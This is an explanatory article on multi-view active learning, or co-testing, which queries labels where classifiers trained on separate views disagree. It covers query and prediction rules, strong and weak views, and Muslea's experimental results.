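# Multi-view active learning and querying where views disagree

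## What is a view, and why request a label where two views disagree?

Multi-view active learning is a machine learning method for training a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, with as few labels from people as possible. It applies when every example has two or more separate descriptions, called views. For instance, one view of a web page is the words on the page, and another is the words in links to it. The method trains one classifier on each view, runs them all on unlabeled examples, and asks a person to label an example on which they disagree. It then repeats the training with the new label included. *Selective Sampling With Redundant Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2000) introduced the idea under the name co-testing, which refers to a family of algorithms.

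### Choosing what to label

Most classifiers learn from examples that a person has labeled, and labeling takes time and money. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. Collecting unlabeled recordings takes much less time and money.

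In active learning the algorithm picks the examples that a person labels, whereas in passive learning it receives a training set that someone picked at random. Each example the algorithm picks is a query. The usual setup has a small set of labeled examples, a large pool of unlabeled ones, a person who supplies labels (also called an "oracle" or "annotator") and a budget, which is the number of labels the person will give. The algorithm trains a classifier on the labeled set, uses some rule to choose one example from the pool, and asks the person to label it. That example moves to the labeled set, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same loop for work with large language models, except that a language model may now write new examples, and may replace the person or work beside one.

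Queries drawn from a pool are real examples. Some early systems composed their own queries instead. Settles recounts that when Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters, many of the images were hybrids that no reader could recognize as any character.

Settles also illustrates how much it can help to choose carefully which points to label. In one example, a classifier learns to tell which of two overlapping clouds each of 400 points came from. It got 70% of the remaining points right after training on 30 random points, and 90% after training on 30 chosen ones. On a real task, telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random posts and 81% with chosen ones.

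Learning can be seen as eliminating hypotheses, the candidate rules that the algorithm could end up with. The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with all labels seen so far. Some labels are more useful than others because a new label removes only the hypotheses that get it wrong. If every remaining hypothesis would have predicted the label, it removes none of them.

Uncertainty sampling, one of two rules for picking queries that were already standard when co-testing appeared, trains one classifier and queries the example on which it is least confident. With two categories and a classifier that outputs probabilities, this is the example whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology and found that uncertainty sampling was still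 dominant among 33 recent projects with human annotators. The rule is simple, but it needs a classifier whose confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2006), in *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, also point out that active learners often query examples that the classifier already gets right, but with low confidence.

Query by committee trains several classifiers from the version space, the set of classifiers consistent with the labels so far, and requests a label for the example that splits their votes most evenly. With two categories, either label eliminates roughly half of the version space. Like uncertainty sampling, this is a single-view rule because it pools all the features (the recorded properties of an example) into one description.

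### What a view is

A view is one of several disjoint sets of features describing the same example. Blum and Mitchell (1998) first formalized the idea in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, using web pages as their example. They wanted a program to find particular kinds of pages on university web sites, such as faculty home pages. One view of a page is the words on it, where the phrase "research interests" is weak evidence of a faculty home page. The other view is the words in the links that point to it, where "my advisor" is evidence of the same thing. Different people usually write the page and the links, so a misleading page may not also have misleading links.

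Formally, an example x is a pair (x₁, x₂), one part per view. Blum and Mitchell assume that there is a rule f₁ for the first view and a rule f₂ for the second such that f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂) both equal the correct label for every example that can occur. Either view alone would then be enough to learn the concept, given enough labels. Such a view is called a strong view. The assumption is hard to satisfy with real data. *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, Muslea's 2002 doctoral thesis, gives an example with three links that all read "Neural Nets". Two lead to course pages and one leads to a list of somebody's papers, so no rule that uses only the link text can classify all three correctly.

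In co-training, which Blum and Mitchell built on this assumption, each view's classifier labels the unlabeled examples it is most confident about, and those labels become training data for the other view's classifier. A person provides only the first few labels. Co-testing instead uses the two views to choose which examples a person should label next.

### Four outcomes

Take two classifiers, one per view, and a task with two categories. Any example falls under one of four outcomes.

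| Outcome | First classifier | Second classifier | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | no |
| Only the first wrong | wrong | right | yes |
| Only the second wrong | right | wrong | yes |
| Both wrong | wrong | wrong | no |

A contention point is an unlabeled example that the classifiers of different views label differently. A page cannot both be and not be a faculty page, so at least one classifier is wrong at every contention point. When two classifiers choose between two categories, exactly one is wrong, but with more categories both may be. The disagreement shows that there is an error even without the true label, and a person's label then shows which classifier made it. That label also gives the mistaken classifier a training example that it had got wrong.

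Agreement carries no such guarantee. If both classifiers label a page "faculty", they are either both right or both wrong, and the two cases can't be told apart without the true label. When both are wrong, the example is called a shared error. A method that queries only contention points will never query a shared error while the classifiers still agree on it.

A little bookkeeping shows how much this can hide. Let d be the probability that the classifiers disagree and s the probability of a shared error. Each classifier's error rate is the probability that it alone is wrong plus s, so the two rates add up to

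error₁ + error₂ = d + 2s.

We can estimate d by counting disagreements in the pool, but we can't observe s this way. Suppose each classifier is wrong on 100 pages out of 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, we would expect about 10 shared errors and 180 contention points. If the two classifiers make exactly the same mistakes, there are 100 shared errors and no contention points, although both classifiers are as accurate as before.

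*Multi-View Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2010) describes the same division using sets. S₁ and S₂ are the sets of examples that the two classifiers label positive, and S* is the set that the best possible classifier labels positive. The contention points are S₁ ⊕ S₂, the examples in exactly one of S₁ and S₂. The shared errors are the examples in both S₁ and S₂ but not in S*, and those in S* but in neither S₁ nor S₂. Querying the contention points can help with the shared errors only if the contention points carry some information about them, which is sometimes the case.

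### The faculty example

Muslea and colleagues illustrated co-testing with the task of telling faculty from the rest of the staff in a computer science department. One view contains only a person's salary, and the other only the office number. Faculty are the people who earn more than $65,000, and they are also the people whose office number is below 300. The algorithm has to learn these thresholds, and it uses the same simple rule in each view. It finds the two labeled people of opposite category whose values are closest together and puts the threshold halfway between them.

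The algorithm learns a salary threshold of $50,000 and an office-number threshold of 400 from a few labeled employees, and both are too loose. The classifiers disagree about people who earn more than $50,000 but sit in office 400 or above, and about people who earn less but sit below office 400.

The first query, Q1, is the contention point on which both classifiers are most confident, which here means the one farthest from the two thresholds. (Muslea and colleagues add the two distances, while Muslea's thesis uses the smaller one. Co-testing also has other selection rules.) Both thresholds are too loose, so both classifiers accept every real faculty member and disagree only about non-faculty. Q1 is therefore non-faculty. After retraining, the office threshold drops to 300 and the salary threshold stays the same.

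Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the highest office number among the labeled faculty is 250 and the lowest among the labeled non-faculty is 550, so the midpoint is 400. Q1 is someone in office 350 who earns $15,000. Once Q1 is labeled non-faculty, the closest office numbers with opposite labels are 250 and 350, and the midpoint becomes 300.

Now the classifiers disagree about people who earn more than $50,000 and sit in office 300 or above. The second query, Q2, is one of these people and is again non-faculty. If the lowest-paid labeled faculty member earns $70,000 and the highest-paid labeled non-faculty member earns $30,000, then a Q2 who earns $60,000 moves the midpoint from $50,000 to $65,000. Both thresholds are now correct. The classifiers agree on every unlabeled employee, so co-testing stops after two queries. Uncertainty sampling on salary alone would have started with whoever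 earns closest to $50,000 and then narrowed the range containing the threshold. Muslea estimates that each of those queries would remove about half of the version space.

At the start, both views wrongly counted as faculty anyone who earned between $50,000 and $65,000 and had an office from 300 to 399. These people were shared errors, and no query could have selected them because the views agreed. Q1 corrected the office threshold, so the views then disagreed about them, and Q2 corrected the salary threshold. A label elsewhere can therefore repair one view and turn a shared error into a contention point.

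Querying where the views disagree does not always work this well. Muslea's thesis also has a version of the department with five ranks: graduate students, post-docs, and assistant, associate and full professors. Suppose both thresholds fall exactly on the border between graduate students and post-docs. Both classifiers then count every post-doc as faculty and agree about the whole department, so there is nothing left to query. In a proof that covers such cases, Muslea uses a learning rule that picks its threshold at random from the version space, so it can be rerun until the classifiers disagree. The midpoint rule has no random element, so querying would stop with the post-docs still misclassified.

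### What separate views add to a committee

Committee methods also select examples that hypotheses disagree on, but one reason to use views is that a single label can eliminate far more than half of a version space. Muslea and colleagues describe an unlabeled example that only one surviving hypothesis in the first view labels positive, while all but one in the second view label it positive. If the person labels it positive, the first version space shrinks to a single hypothesis; if the person labels it negative, the second one does. They call this an extreme case, but selecting examples that split a committee evenly would not favor such an example.

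Rare cases are the other part of the reason to request labels where views disagree. Muslea and colleagues describe a problem with 10,000 true-or-false features, in which an example is positive if three features in the first view are true or, equivalently, if three features in the second view are false. A fourth feature in the first view is irrelevant but true in 99% of examples. The learning algorithm keeps the most specific rule that fits the positive examples seen so far. The fourth feature was true in all of them, so the rule wrongly requires it.

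When a committee learns from all the features at once, its members are all likely to learn the same false requirement, that the fourth feature must be true. They then reject the rare positive examples in which it is false, so they never disagree about one, and learning stops with the wrong rule. With separate views, only the first classifier learns this requirement. The second does not use the fourth feature, so it accepts the rare positives. The two classifiers disagree on these examples, which makes them contention points, and querying one is enough to correct the rule. If each view has its own feature with a rare value, co-testing still learns the right rule unless the two rare values always occur together in the pool.

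A shared error stopped the committee, and the views avoided this problem because they made mistakes on different examples. *Multi-view Active Learning*, Muslea's slides on the thesis, names two assumptions behind this. If the views are uncorrelated once the label is known, they are unlikely to make the same mistake, so mistakes tend to show up as contention points. If the views are compatible, meaning that perfect learning is possible in both, every contention point is a mistake that more labels can fix.

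Two questions remain. The first is how many labels co-testing saves compared with random choice and the single-view rules, and when anyone can prove a saving in advance. The second is what happens to errors that the views share, since co-testing doesn't query examples on which the classifiers agree.

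## How does co-testing pick its queries and make its predictions?

In the faculty example both thresholds ended up correct, so either one could have made the final predictions. On real data the classifiers may still disagree when the labeling budget runs out. Co-testing therefore needs a rule for turning several classifiers into one, as well as a rule for choosing which contention points to query. Each pair of rules defines a different version of co-testing.

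### The algorithm for k views

Muslea gives the algorithm for any number k of views, V₁ to Vₖ, where every feature belongs to exactly one view. The inputs are the views, a base learner (the algorithm that turns labeled examples into a classifier), a set L of labeled examples, a set U of unlabeled ones and the number N of queries. The algorithm repeats these steps N times:

1. Train one classifier per view, h₁ to hₖ, on the examples in L, using only that view's features.
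2. Run all k classifiers on U and collect the contention points, the examples on which at least two classifiers give different labels.
3. Choose one contention point with the query rule.
4. Ask the person for its label and move the example from U to L.

With more than two views, a single classifier that disagrees with the others is enough to create a contention point, and that classifier may be the correct one. Querying stops early if no contention points remain. After the last query, an output rule combines h₁ to hₖ into the classifier that makes the predictions.

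### Picking the query

Naive co-testing picks a contention point at random. It needs only the predicted labels, so it works with any base learner, including those that give no usable confidence estimates. Muslea used a decision-tree learner that reports no confidence and another learner whose estimates were extremely poor when training data was scarce.

Aggressive co-testing looks at the least confident classifier on each contention point, and picks the point where that classifier is most confident:

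Q = argmax over contention points x of [ minᵢ Confidence(hᵢ(x)) ].

Conservative co-testing picks the point where the most and least confident classifiers are closest together:

Q = argmin over contention points x of [ maxᵢ Confidence(hᵢ(x)) − minᵢ Confidence(hᵢ(x)) ].

Here are three invented contention points from the task of classifying pages as course pages or other pages. Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label it predicts.

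| Web page | Page-text classifier | Link classifier | Lower confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | course, 0.99 | other, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| B | other, 0.85 | course, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C | course, 0.55 | other, 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The aggressive rule picks B, the conservative rule picks C, and the naive rule picks each page with probability 1/3. Adding the two confidences, as in the 2000 version of the faculty example, would give A the highest score (1.69 against 1.65 for B). Taking the minimum prevents one classifier's high confidence from offsetting the other's low confidence.

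On clean data, page B is a good query because one of the classifiers mislabels it with a confidence of at least 0.80. Confidence tends to be high where most hypotheses in the version space assign the same label. If that label is wrong, learning the correct label removes most of the version space, whereas a query near the decision boundary removes about half.

With noisy data, the views may confidently disagree for a reason that labeling can't fix. In the "Neural Nets" example, the link classifier confidently labels all three pages "course", and the page-text classifier confidently labels the list of papers "other". The aggressive rule would tend to query that example, but its label would do little to improve the link classifier, since the same words usually do lead to a course. Muslea calls these "unfixable mistakes" and reports that they made up most of the high-confidence contention points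 in the course-page task, because links rarely contain more than a handful of words. Training removes the fixable mistakes and leaves the unfixable ones in the pool, so an aggressive learner may waste a growing share of its queries. Muslea also notes in the thesis that querying an example the person mislabels is either uninformative or misleading.

Muslea recommends the conservative rule for such data. The rule passes over a page like A, where a long text gives a very confident prediction and a three-word link gives a low-confidence one. It helps against noise only to the extent that noise makes the two confidences unequal, because the formula uses the gap between them and ignores how high they are. If both classifiers were 0.99 confident in opposite labels, the gap would be zero and the rule would select that page over C.

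More recent methods have the same issue. *Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a method that chooses individual pixels in an image for a person to label. Its disagreement score is less sensitive to noise that no amount of data can remove, but it does not reflect how confident the predictions are. The method therefore adds an entropy term, which measures how evenly the predicted probability is spread over the categories.

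Co-testing can also apply any single-view rule, such as uncertainty sampling, to the contention points alone. There are usually far fewer contention points than unlabeled examples, so co-testing can use rules that would take too much computing time on the whole pool.

### Making the final prediction

A weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each label and outputs the label with the largest total:

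h_out(x) = argmax over labels l of Σ Confidence(hᵢ(x)), summed over the classifiers that predict l.

With two views, this means following the more confident classifier, so the prediction for page A is "course".

A majority vote counts each classifier once and ignores confidence. Muslea suggests it for three or more views when the base learner's confidence is unreliable. With two views, every disagreement is a tie. With three views and two categories, the weighted and majority votes nearly always agree if confidence is the probability of the predicted label. Each vote then weighs at least 0.5, so two matching votes weigh at least 1, and the opposing vote can't weigh more than 1. The two rules can differ when there are more categories or when confidence is measured on another scale, such as distance from a threshold.

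Winner-takes-all keeps only one classifier, the one from the view that made the fewest mistakes on the N queries:

h_out = argmin over h₁, …, hₖ of Mistakes(hᵢ).

Winner-takes-all prediction suits two-view tasks in which the classifiers' confidence is unreliable. Suppose there are two categories and 40 queries, and we count the wrong predictions each classifier made before the labels arrived. The classifiers disagreed on every query, so exactly one was wrong each time. If the link classifier was wrong 28 times, the page-text classifier was wrong 12 times, so it makes the final predictions.

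Those 12 mistakes in 40 are a poor estimate of the winner's error rate, because all 40 examples were contention points. Comparing the two views' mistakes can still show which view is better. Shared errors add the same amount to both error rates, so the difference between the rates depends only on the examples where one classifier alone is wrong. Random contention points are a fair sample of those examples. However, the classifiers change after every query, so early mistakes count against a view even if it has improved since.

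### Strong and weak views

Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2003), in *Active Learning with Strong and Weak Views*, extended co-testing beyond the strong views discussed so far to include weak views, from which one can learn only a concept strictly more general or more specific than the target. A classifier trained on a weak view may be very accurate, but for that other concept. For example, an email's sender may be enough to tell work messages from personal ones, but not to tell which work folder a message belongs in.

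The case study was wrapper induction, the task of learning rules that extract a particular item from web pages with a similar layout. Suppose a page gives a restaurant's name, then its phone number in italics after the word "Phone:", then its cuisine. A forward rule starts at the top of the page and skips everything until it reaches "Phone:" and the tag that opens the italics. A backward rule starts at the bottom and goes back to the word "Cuisine", then to a number in parentheses. Both rules find the start of "(800) 111-1717", and similar rules find its end. The forward rule relies on the text before the item and the backward rule on the text after it, which gives two separate views, both strong.

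The third view is the item's content. A phone number fits the pattern of a number in parentheses, another number, a dash and a final number. This view is weak because fax and mobile numbers fit the same pattern, so it describes a more general concept than the number we want. The learner for this view uses only correct examples of the item. It records the range of lengths in tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks), the types of token that occur, and the patterns at the start and end.

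A weak view can also be too specific. Muslea's example is DISCOTEX, a system that extracts data from job advertisements. Besides its main extraction rules, it learned rules of thumb from the extracted data. One was that a job requiring C++ and CORBA (a standard for connecting programs) involves Windows. Such a rule covers only some advertisements, but it can fill in an item that the main rules miss.

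When some views are weak, co-testing counts only disagreements between strong views as contention points. A weak view disagrees with the strong ones so often that these disagreements would outnumber those between strong views, and co-testing does not aim to correct the weak view's mistakes. It uses weak views in two other ways.

One use of the constraints learned from the content is to break ties. If the forward and backward rules extract different strings, co-testing predicts the string that violates fewer of these constraints.

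The other is to find contention points where both strong views are probably wrong. Let n₁ be the number of content constraints that the forward rule's string violates, and n₂ the number that the backward rule's string violates. The aggressive version for this task queries the page with the largest min(n₁, n₂).

Suppose every phone number so far had six tokens, all numbers or punctuation, and followed the pattern above. On one page, the forward rule extracts "(800) 555-0142" and the backward rule extracts "(800) 555-0142 ext. 12". The first string violates no constraints and the second violates three (length, token types and ending), so the minimum is 0. On another page, the forward rule extracts the opening hours, "Mon-Fri 9-5", which violate two constraints because they contain words and don't start with a number in parentheses. The backward rule extracts "Suite 210", which violates all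 four. The minimum is 2, so this page becomes the query. Its label corrects both rules, while a label for the other page would probably correct only the backward rule.

This kind of query needs more than two possible answers, because with only two categories, one of two disagreeing classifiers is always right. It also doesn't catch errors that both views make. If both rules extract "Suite 210", the page is not a contention point, so co-testing won't query it even though the string breaks every constraint.

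### Committees that share one set of features

Muslea describes co-testing as a committee method with one member per view. The members differ because they use different features, whereas the members of a single-view committee have to differ for some other reason.

The original query by committee draws its members at random from the version space. SG-net uses two classifiers, one that labels as many unlabeled examples positive as it can and one that labels as many negative as it can. Query-by-Bagging trains each member on a random resample of the labeled examples. For language models, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists varying the starting values, the training settings and the subset of the data as ways to build a committee. Some current work treats committees and views as variants of one idea. *Inconsistency-based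 Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* (2025) groups together methods that look for contradictions between several models, several views of one scene, or a model's outputs on altered copies of an input.

A common score for how much a committee disagrees is vote entropy:

H(x) = −Σ (v(y)/C) log(v(y)/C), summed over the labels y,

where v(y) is the number of members that vote for label y and C is the size of the committee. Using logarithms to base 2, a committee of five that splits 3–2 scores about 0.97, and a unanimous one scores 0. With only two views, every contention point is a 1–1 split and scores exactly 1. Vote entropy can't rank these points, so two-view co-testing has to choose by confidence, by a weak view or at random.

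Committee methods often require more of the base learner than co-testing does. Query by committee doesn't work with STALKER, the program that learns the forward and backward rules, because STALKER can't sample rules at random from the version space. Uncertainty sampling doesn't work either, because STALKER doesn't output confidence estimates. Boosting builds a varied committee by using mistakes on the training set, and STALKER rarely makes any. Bagging does work with STALKER, but resampling a handful of examples yields only a few distinct training sets. Co-testing needs only STALKER's extractions, but unlike single-view methods, it can't run on a task without two views.

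### The rare feature, step by step

The earlier problem with 10,000 true-or-false features shows how much the source of a committee's variety can matter. The first view's features are a₁, a₂, … and the second view's are b₁, b₂, …. The correct rule requires a₁, a₂ and a₃ to all be true or, equivalently, b₁, b₂ and b₃ to all be false. The feature a₄ is the irrelevant one that is true in 99% of examples.

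Muslea and colleagues use a base learner called FIND-S, which ignores negative examples. It starts by requiring every value in the first positive example, then drops any requirement that a later positive example breaks.

Suppose the other irrelevant features are each true half the time, independently. Every new positive example then removes about half of the remaining false requirements. After 20 positive examples, the expected number left is about 0.02. But a₄ is true in all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. So with all the features in one set, FIND-S usually keeps the false requirement that a₄ be true and rejects the 1% of positives in which a₄ is false.

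Resampling doesn't help. If a₄ is true in every positive example in the training set, it is also true in every positive example in any resample. Every committee member therefore requires a₄, and the vote entropy on the rare positives is 0.

With two views, each rare positive is a contention point, and querying one makes FIND-S drop the requirement on a₄. This works only if the pool contains a rare positive, and a pool with 300 positives has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding it takes no extra labels, whereas random labeling would go through 100 positive examples on average before reaching one.

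### Testing the argument

The example is a fair criticism of committees that rerun FIND-S on resampled data, but it is weaker against query by committee in its original form. The version space also contains the correct rule, which omits a₄. If the labeled negatives can be ruled out without a₄, half of the rules in the version space require it and half don't. The probability that five rules drawn at random all treat a₄ the same way is only 1/16. In all other cases, they would disagree on the rare positives, and the committee could query one. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) states that committee members should represent different areas of the version space. The FIND-S committee fails to meet this requirement because FIND-S always returns the most specific rule that fits its data.

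Muslea and colleagues themselves conjectured that separate views help because they produce independent committee members, and that any committee method that encourages as much variation might do as well. If so, views are a convenient way to get that variation when the features split naturally, and they work even when nobody knows how to sample the version space.

The argument also depends on which examples have the rare values. Suppose the other view also has an irrelevant feature, b₄, that is true in 99% of examples. Each classifier now has one false requirement. If the rare values occur independently, the positive examples divide as follows.

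| a₄ | b₄ | Share of positives | Classifier using a | Classifier using b | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 98.01% | accepts | accepts | both right |
| false | true | 0.99% | rejects | accepts | contention point |
| true | false | 0.99% | accepts | rejects | contention point |
| false | false | 0.01% | rejects | rejects | shared error |

In this example, co-testing can correct even the errors that both classifiers share. Once a query removes the requirement on a₄, the examples in the last row become contention points, because only the classifier using b still rejects them. A single positive example with one rare value is enough to start this process.

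If the two rare values always occur together, the middle rows are empty. The shared errors then make up 1% of the positives, there are no contention points, and learning stops with two wrong rules. Muslea and colleagues call this highly unlikely, which is reasonable for independent features. But on real data, one cause can make both views unusual. Muslea's thesis notes that course pages fall into clumps, such as artificial intelligence courses and theory courses, and that a page and the links to it usually belong to the same clump. If the training set has no theory courses, the words on a theory page and the words in its links may both be unfamiliar, and both classifiers may reject the page.

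Labeling errors would also break the example, because FIND-S never restores a requirement it has dropped. If a person labels even one negative example positive and a₁ is false in it, FIND-S permanently loses the requirement on a₁, however many correct labels follow.

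## How many labels has it saved in experiments?

The rare-feature problem is an invented example that suits separate views. Muslea's 2006 study tested co-testing on real data from three classification tasks and 33 wrapper-induction tasks. The classification results mostly show which method was more accurate with the same number of labels. We get closer to a count of labels saved from the wrapper results.

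### Three classification tasks

One task was to tell advertisements from other images on web pages, and another was to find course pages. The third came from a translation system that takes the discourse tree (a diagram of how a text's parts relate) of a Japanese text and rewrites it in an English-like form. That task has seven categories.

| Task | Examples | First view | Second view | Starting labels | Queries per round | Final labels |
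|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 3,279 | words in the caption and in related web addresses | the image's size, shape and server | 150 | 10 | 550 |
| Course pages | 1,042 | words on the page | words in links to it | 6 | 1 | 181 |
| Discourse trees | 11,193 | the current state of the parser | the Japanese tree | 110 | 20 | 2,110 |

Muslea used ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the examples into ten parts, running every method ten times with a different part held back for testing each time, and averaging the results. By the last round, each method had labels for about a fifth of the examples it could query.

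The experiments compared co-testing with random sampling, uncertainty sampling, a two-member query by committee, and five-member committees built by bagging and by boosting. These baselines all trained on the pooled features of both views. Co-testing used the naive rule and winner-takes-all prediction on the advertisements and discourse trees, and the conservative rule with a weighted vote on the course pages.

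Muslea compared the methods at many points along the second half of each learning curve, which plots the error rate against the number of labels. Co-testing wins at a point if its error rate is lower and the difference is statistically significant at the 95% level. If the difference is not significant, the point is a tie. Co-testing never lost. A dash marks a method that Muslea did not run on that task because the base learner could not support it.

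| Rival | Advertisements | Course pages | Discourse trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 19 wins | 70 wins, 21 ties | 49 wins |
| Uncertainty sampling | 17 wins, 2 ties | 89 wins, 2 ties | – |
| Query by committee | – | 31 wins, 60 ties | – |
| Query by bagging | 1 win, 18 ties | 85 wins, 6 ties | 21 wins, 28 ties |
| Query by boosting | 4 wins, 15 ties | 91 wins | 49 wins |

The published table seems to have the headings for course pages and discourse trees swapped. It lists results for query by committee under discourse trees, although Muslea ran that method only on the course pages. The table above switches the headings back. The study also reports that, on the course pages, conservative co-testing beat naive co-testing at 28 points and tied with it at 21. Those add up to 49, the number of points for the discourse trees, so that comparison is less certain.

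Muslea slightly overstates the results in concluding that co-testing clearly outperforms every rival on every task, except for bagging and boosting on the advertisements. Query by committee tied with co-testing at about two thirds of the points on the course pages, and bagging tied with it at more than half of the points on the discourse trees. Neighboring points on a curve also share nearly all their labels, so 85 wins are much weaker evidence than wins in 85 separate experiments.

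On the advertisements, co-testing had almost no advantage over a committee. The base learner for this task compares new images with stored ones, and its confidence estimates were so poor that uncertainty sampling barely beat random choice. A committee built by bagging needs no confidence estimates, and it did about as well as co-testing without using the views. It might have done better with more members, but Muslea kept the committees small because some experiments took more than 50 hours of computing time even with five.

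Co-testing matched or beat its rivals with less information per example. With winner-takes-all prediction, its final classifier uses the features of a single view, while the rivals used both. Muslea also ran the rivals on each view separately, and they did no better than on the pooled features, so co-testing's advantage did not come from just dropping a bad set of features.

We can't work out how many labels were saved from any of these results, because the counts of wins compare error rates at the same number of labels. We would need to know how many labels each method took to reach the same error rate.

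### Thirty-three extraction tasks

In wrapper induction, the natural measure is the number of labels needed to learn a rule that extracts the right item from every page. Muslea ran four methods on 33 tasks, such as extracting prices from a computer shop's catalogue or email addresses from a directory. Each method started with two randomly chosen labeled examples and made at most 18 queries. Muslea used 20-fold cross-validation and counted a task as solved when the learned rule was 100% accurate.

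| Method | Tasks solved, out of 33 | Tasks solved with one query |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive co-testing | 30 | 11 |
| Naive co-testing | 28 | 4 |
| Query by bagging | 12 | 0 |
| Random sampling | 7 | 0 |

Aggressive co-testing needed at most seven queries on each task it solved, and naive co-testing needed at most six on 26 of the 28 tasks it solved. On 12 tasks, only the two versions of co-testing found a perfect rule. On another 18, at least one other method also found one, but co-testing needed the fewest queries. No method found a perfect rule for the remaining three tasks.

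Aggressive co-testing solved 23 tasks with at most nine labels each, counting the two it started with, while random sampling had not solved any of them with 20. It therefore saved more than half of the labels on those tasks. The saving was much larger on some tasks, where random sampling and bagging needed hundreds of queries.

This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because random sampling here differs from naive co-testing only in querying a random unlabeled page instead of a contention point. Both use the same learner and winner-takes-all prediction, so the difference between 28 tasks and 7 comes from the choice of queries.

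But the choice of tasks exaggerates how many labels co-testing would save in ordinary use. The 33 tasks are the hardest of a set of 206. According to Muslea's thesis, STALKER, the rule learner, could solve most of the 206 from one or two random examples, so co-testing could save almost no labels on those. Muslea picked 28 of the 33 because at least one type of rule was still imperfect after 20 random examples, so random sampling was bound to do badly on many of them. The result shows that co-testing can succeed on tasks where random sampling fails, but it is weaker evidence about the average task.

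Muslea also informally compared co-testing with WIEN, an earlier wrapper-induction system that learns from random examples. WIEN failed on 18 of the 33 tasks and needed between 25 and 90 examples on each of the other 15. Both versions of co-testing solved each of those 15 with at most eight examples. However, WIEN uses a different learner, and Muslea had to convert WIEN's labeled pages into STALKER's smaller units, so only part of that gap can be due to the queries.

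Co-testing did much better here than on the advertisements for two reasons. First, the learner, STALKER, improves a rule only when it is given an example that the rule gets wrong, and every contention point is such an example for at least one view. Second, both views are usually good enough to learn a perfect rule from, so most mistakes can be fixed.

### When one view is much worse

Muslea traces the three failures of aggressive co-testing to unequal views. If one view is far less accurate than the other, most contention points are the weaker view's mistakes. When those mistakes are unfixable, the labels help neither view, since the stronger view was already right on these examples.

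One of the thesis's examples is extracting an organization's name from an online address directory. After 20 random examples, the forward rule was right on 98.59% of pages, while the rules that relied on the backward view were right on only 71.83%. If the two views are never wrong on the same page, they disagree on about 30% of pages, and the forward rule is wrong on only about one in 21 of those. We would then expect 17 out of 18 randomly chosen contention points to be mistakes of the backward view.

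On this task, random sampling ended with an error rate of 1.41% and aggressive co-testing with 4.23%. Muslea blames the skewed queries, which explains why co-testing lost its advantage but not fully why it did worse than random sampling. Under the same assumption, a random page would expose a mistake in the forward rule only about one time in 71, even less often than a random contention point would. The skewed examples may have misled the learner, or the result may have been luck, since the task has only 72 examples and the two error rates differ by about two pages.

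Mistakes that one view can never correct stay in the pool as contention points, so a team that tracks only the number of contention points might conclude that there is still a lot to learn when only such mistakes remain.

### Predicting whether the views are good enough

It would help to know in advance whether the views are too unequal. Muslea's thesis proposes a method for this called view validation, which learns from earlier tasks that used the same two views. It works as follows:

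1. For each earlier task, compare a multi-view method with a single-view one on test data. If the single-view method did at least as well, mark the views as inadequate for that task.
2. Train one classifier per view on a few labeled examples from the task.
3. Record how often the two classifiers agree on unlabeled examples, how many training mistakes each one makes, and how complex each one is, along with the differences between them.
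4. Train a decision tree to predict the mark from these measurements.

For a new task, we need only the measurements, which take a handful of labels. Frequent disagreement between the views, or a large gap in their training mistakes, suggests that one view is worse. A much more complex rule in one view suggests that its learner is memorizing the few labeled examples because it can't find a simple pattern.

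Muslea tested this on the 33 wrapper tasks and on 60 text-classification tasks with artificial views. When trained on two thirds of the tasks, the tree was right about 92% of the time on the rest, for both kinds of task. When trained on one third, it was right 90% of the time.

A useful baseline for the 92% accuracy is a program that always gives the more common answer. Only six of the 33 wrapper tasks had inadequate views, so always answering "adequate" would be right 82% of the time. Of the 60 text tasks, 40 had inadequate views, so always answering "inadequate" would be right 67% of the time. The improvement is therefore larger for the text tasks. But Muslea marked the text tasks' views as adequate or inadequate by comparing co-training with a single-view method, so these results measure the views' fitness for co-training and are only indirect evidence about co-testing.

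One of the decision trees for the text tasks was nearly a single threshold. It accepted the views if the classifiers agreed on more than 62% of unlabeled examples and rejected them if they agreed on 59% or less. In between, it accepted the views only if the classifiers' training mistakes differed by a lot, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Muslea attributes this to overfitting, and half of the tree's errors fell in that narrow band.

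View validation suits a company that writes extraction rules for hundreds of web sites and can reuse what it learned from the first few dozen. A one-off project has no earlier tasks to learn from. The method can also detect only that the views are unequal, because high agreement between views doesn't show that they make different mistakes.

### The small tests in the theory papers

Wang and Zhou (2008), in *On Multi-View Active Learning and the Combination with Semi-Supervised Learning*, are best known for a theorem about how few labels the method needs, but they also ran a small experiment on 1,051 pages from the course-page data, including 230 course pages. They set aside a quarter of the pages for testing. The learner started with labels for 10 course pages and 30 other pages. In each round it queried two pages chosen at random from those on which the views disagreed, requesting up to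 136 labels in total. Its average error rate over 20 runs was "generally better" than that of random sampling, with some fluctuation.

A 2010 follow-up ran the same kind of test with a different base learner and found a larger advantage over random sampling. It also used 800 artificial examples, each pairing two unrelated documents from the same category, one for each view. The researchers made three versions of this data, with one, two or four clusters per category, because more clusters make the views more correlated. The method beat random sampling by a wide margin in all three.

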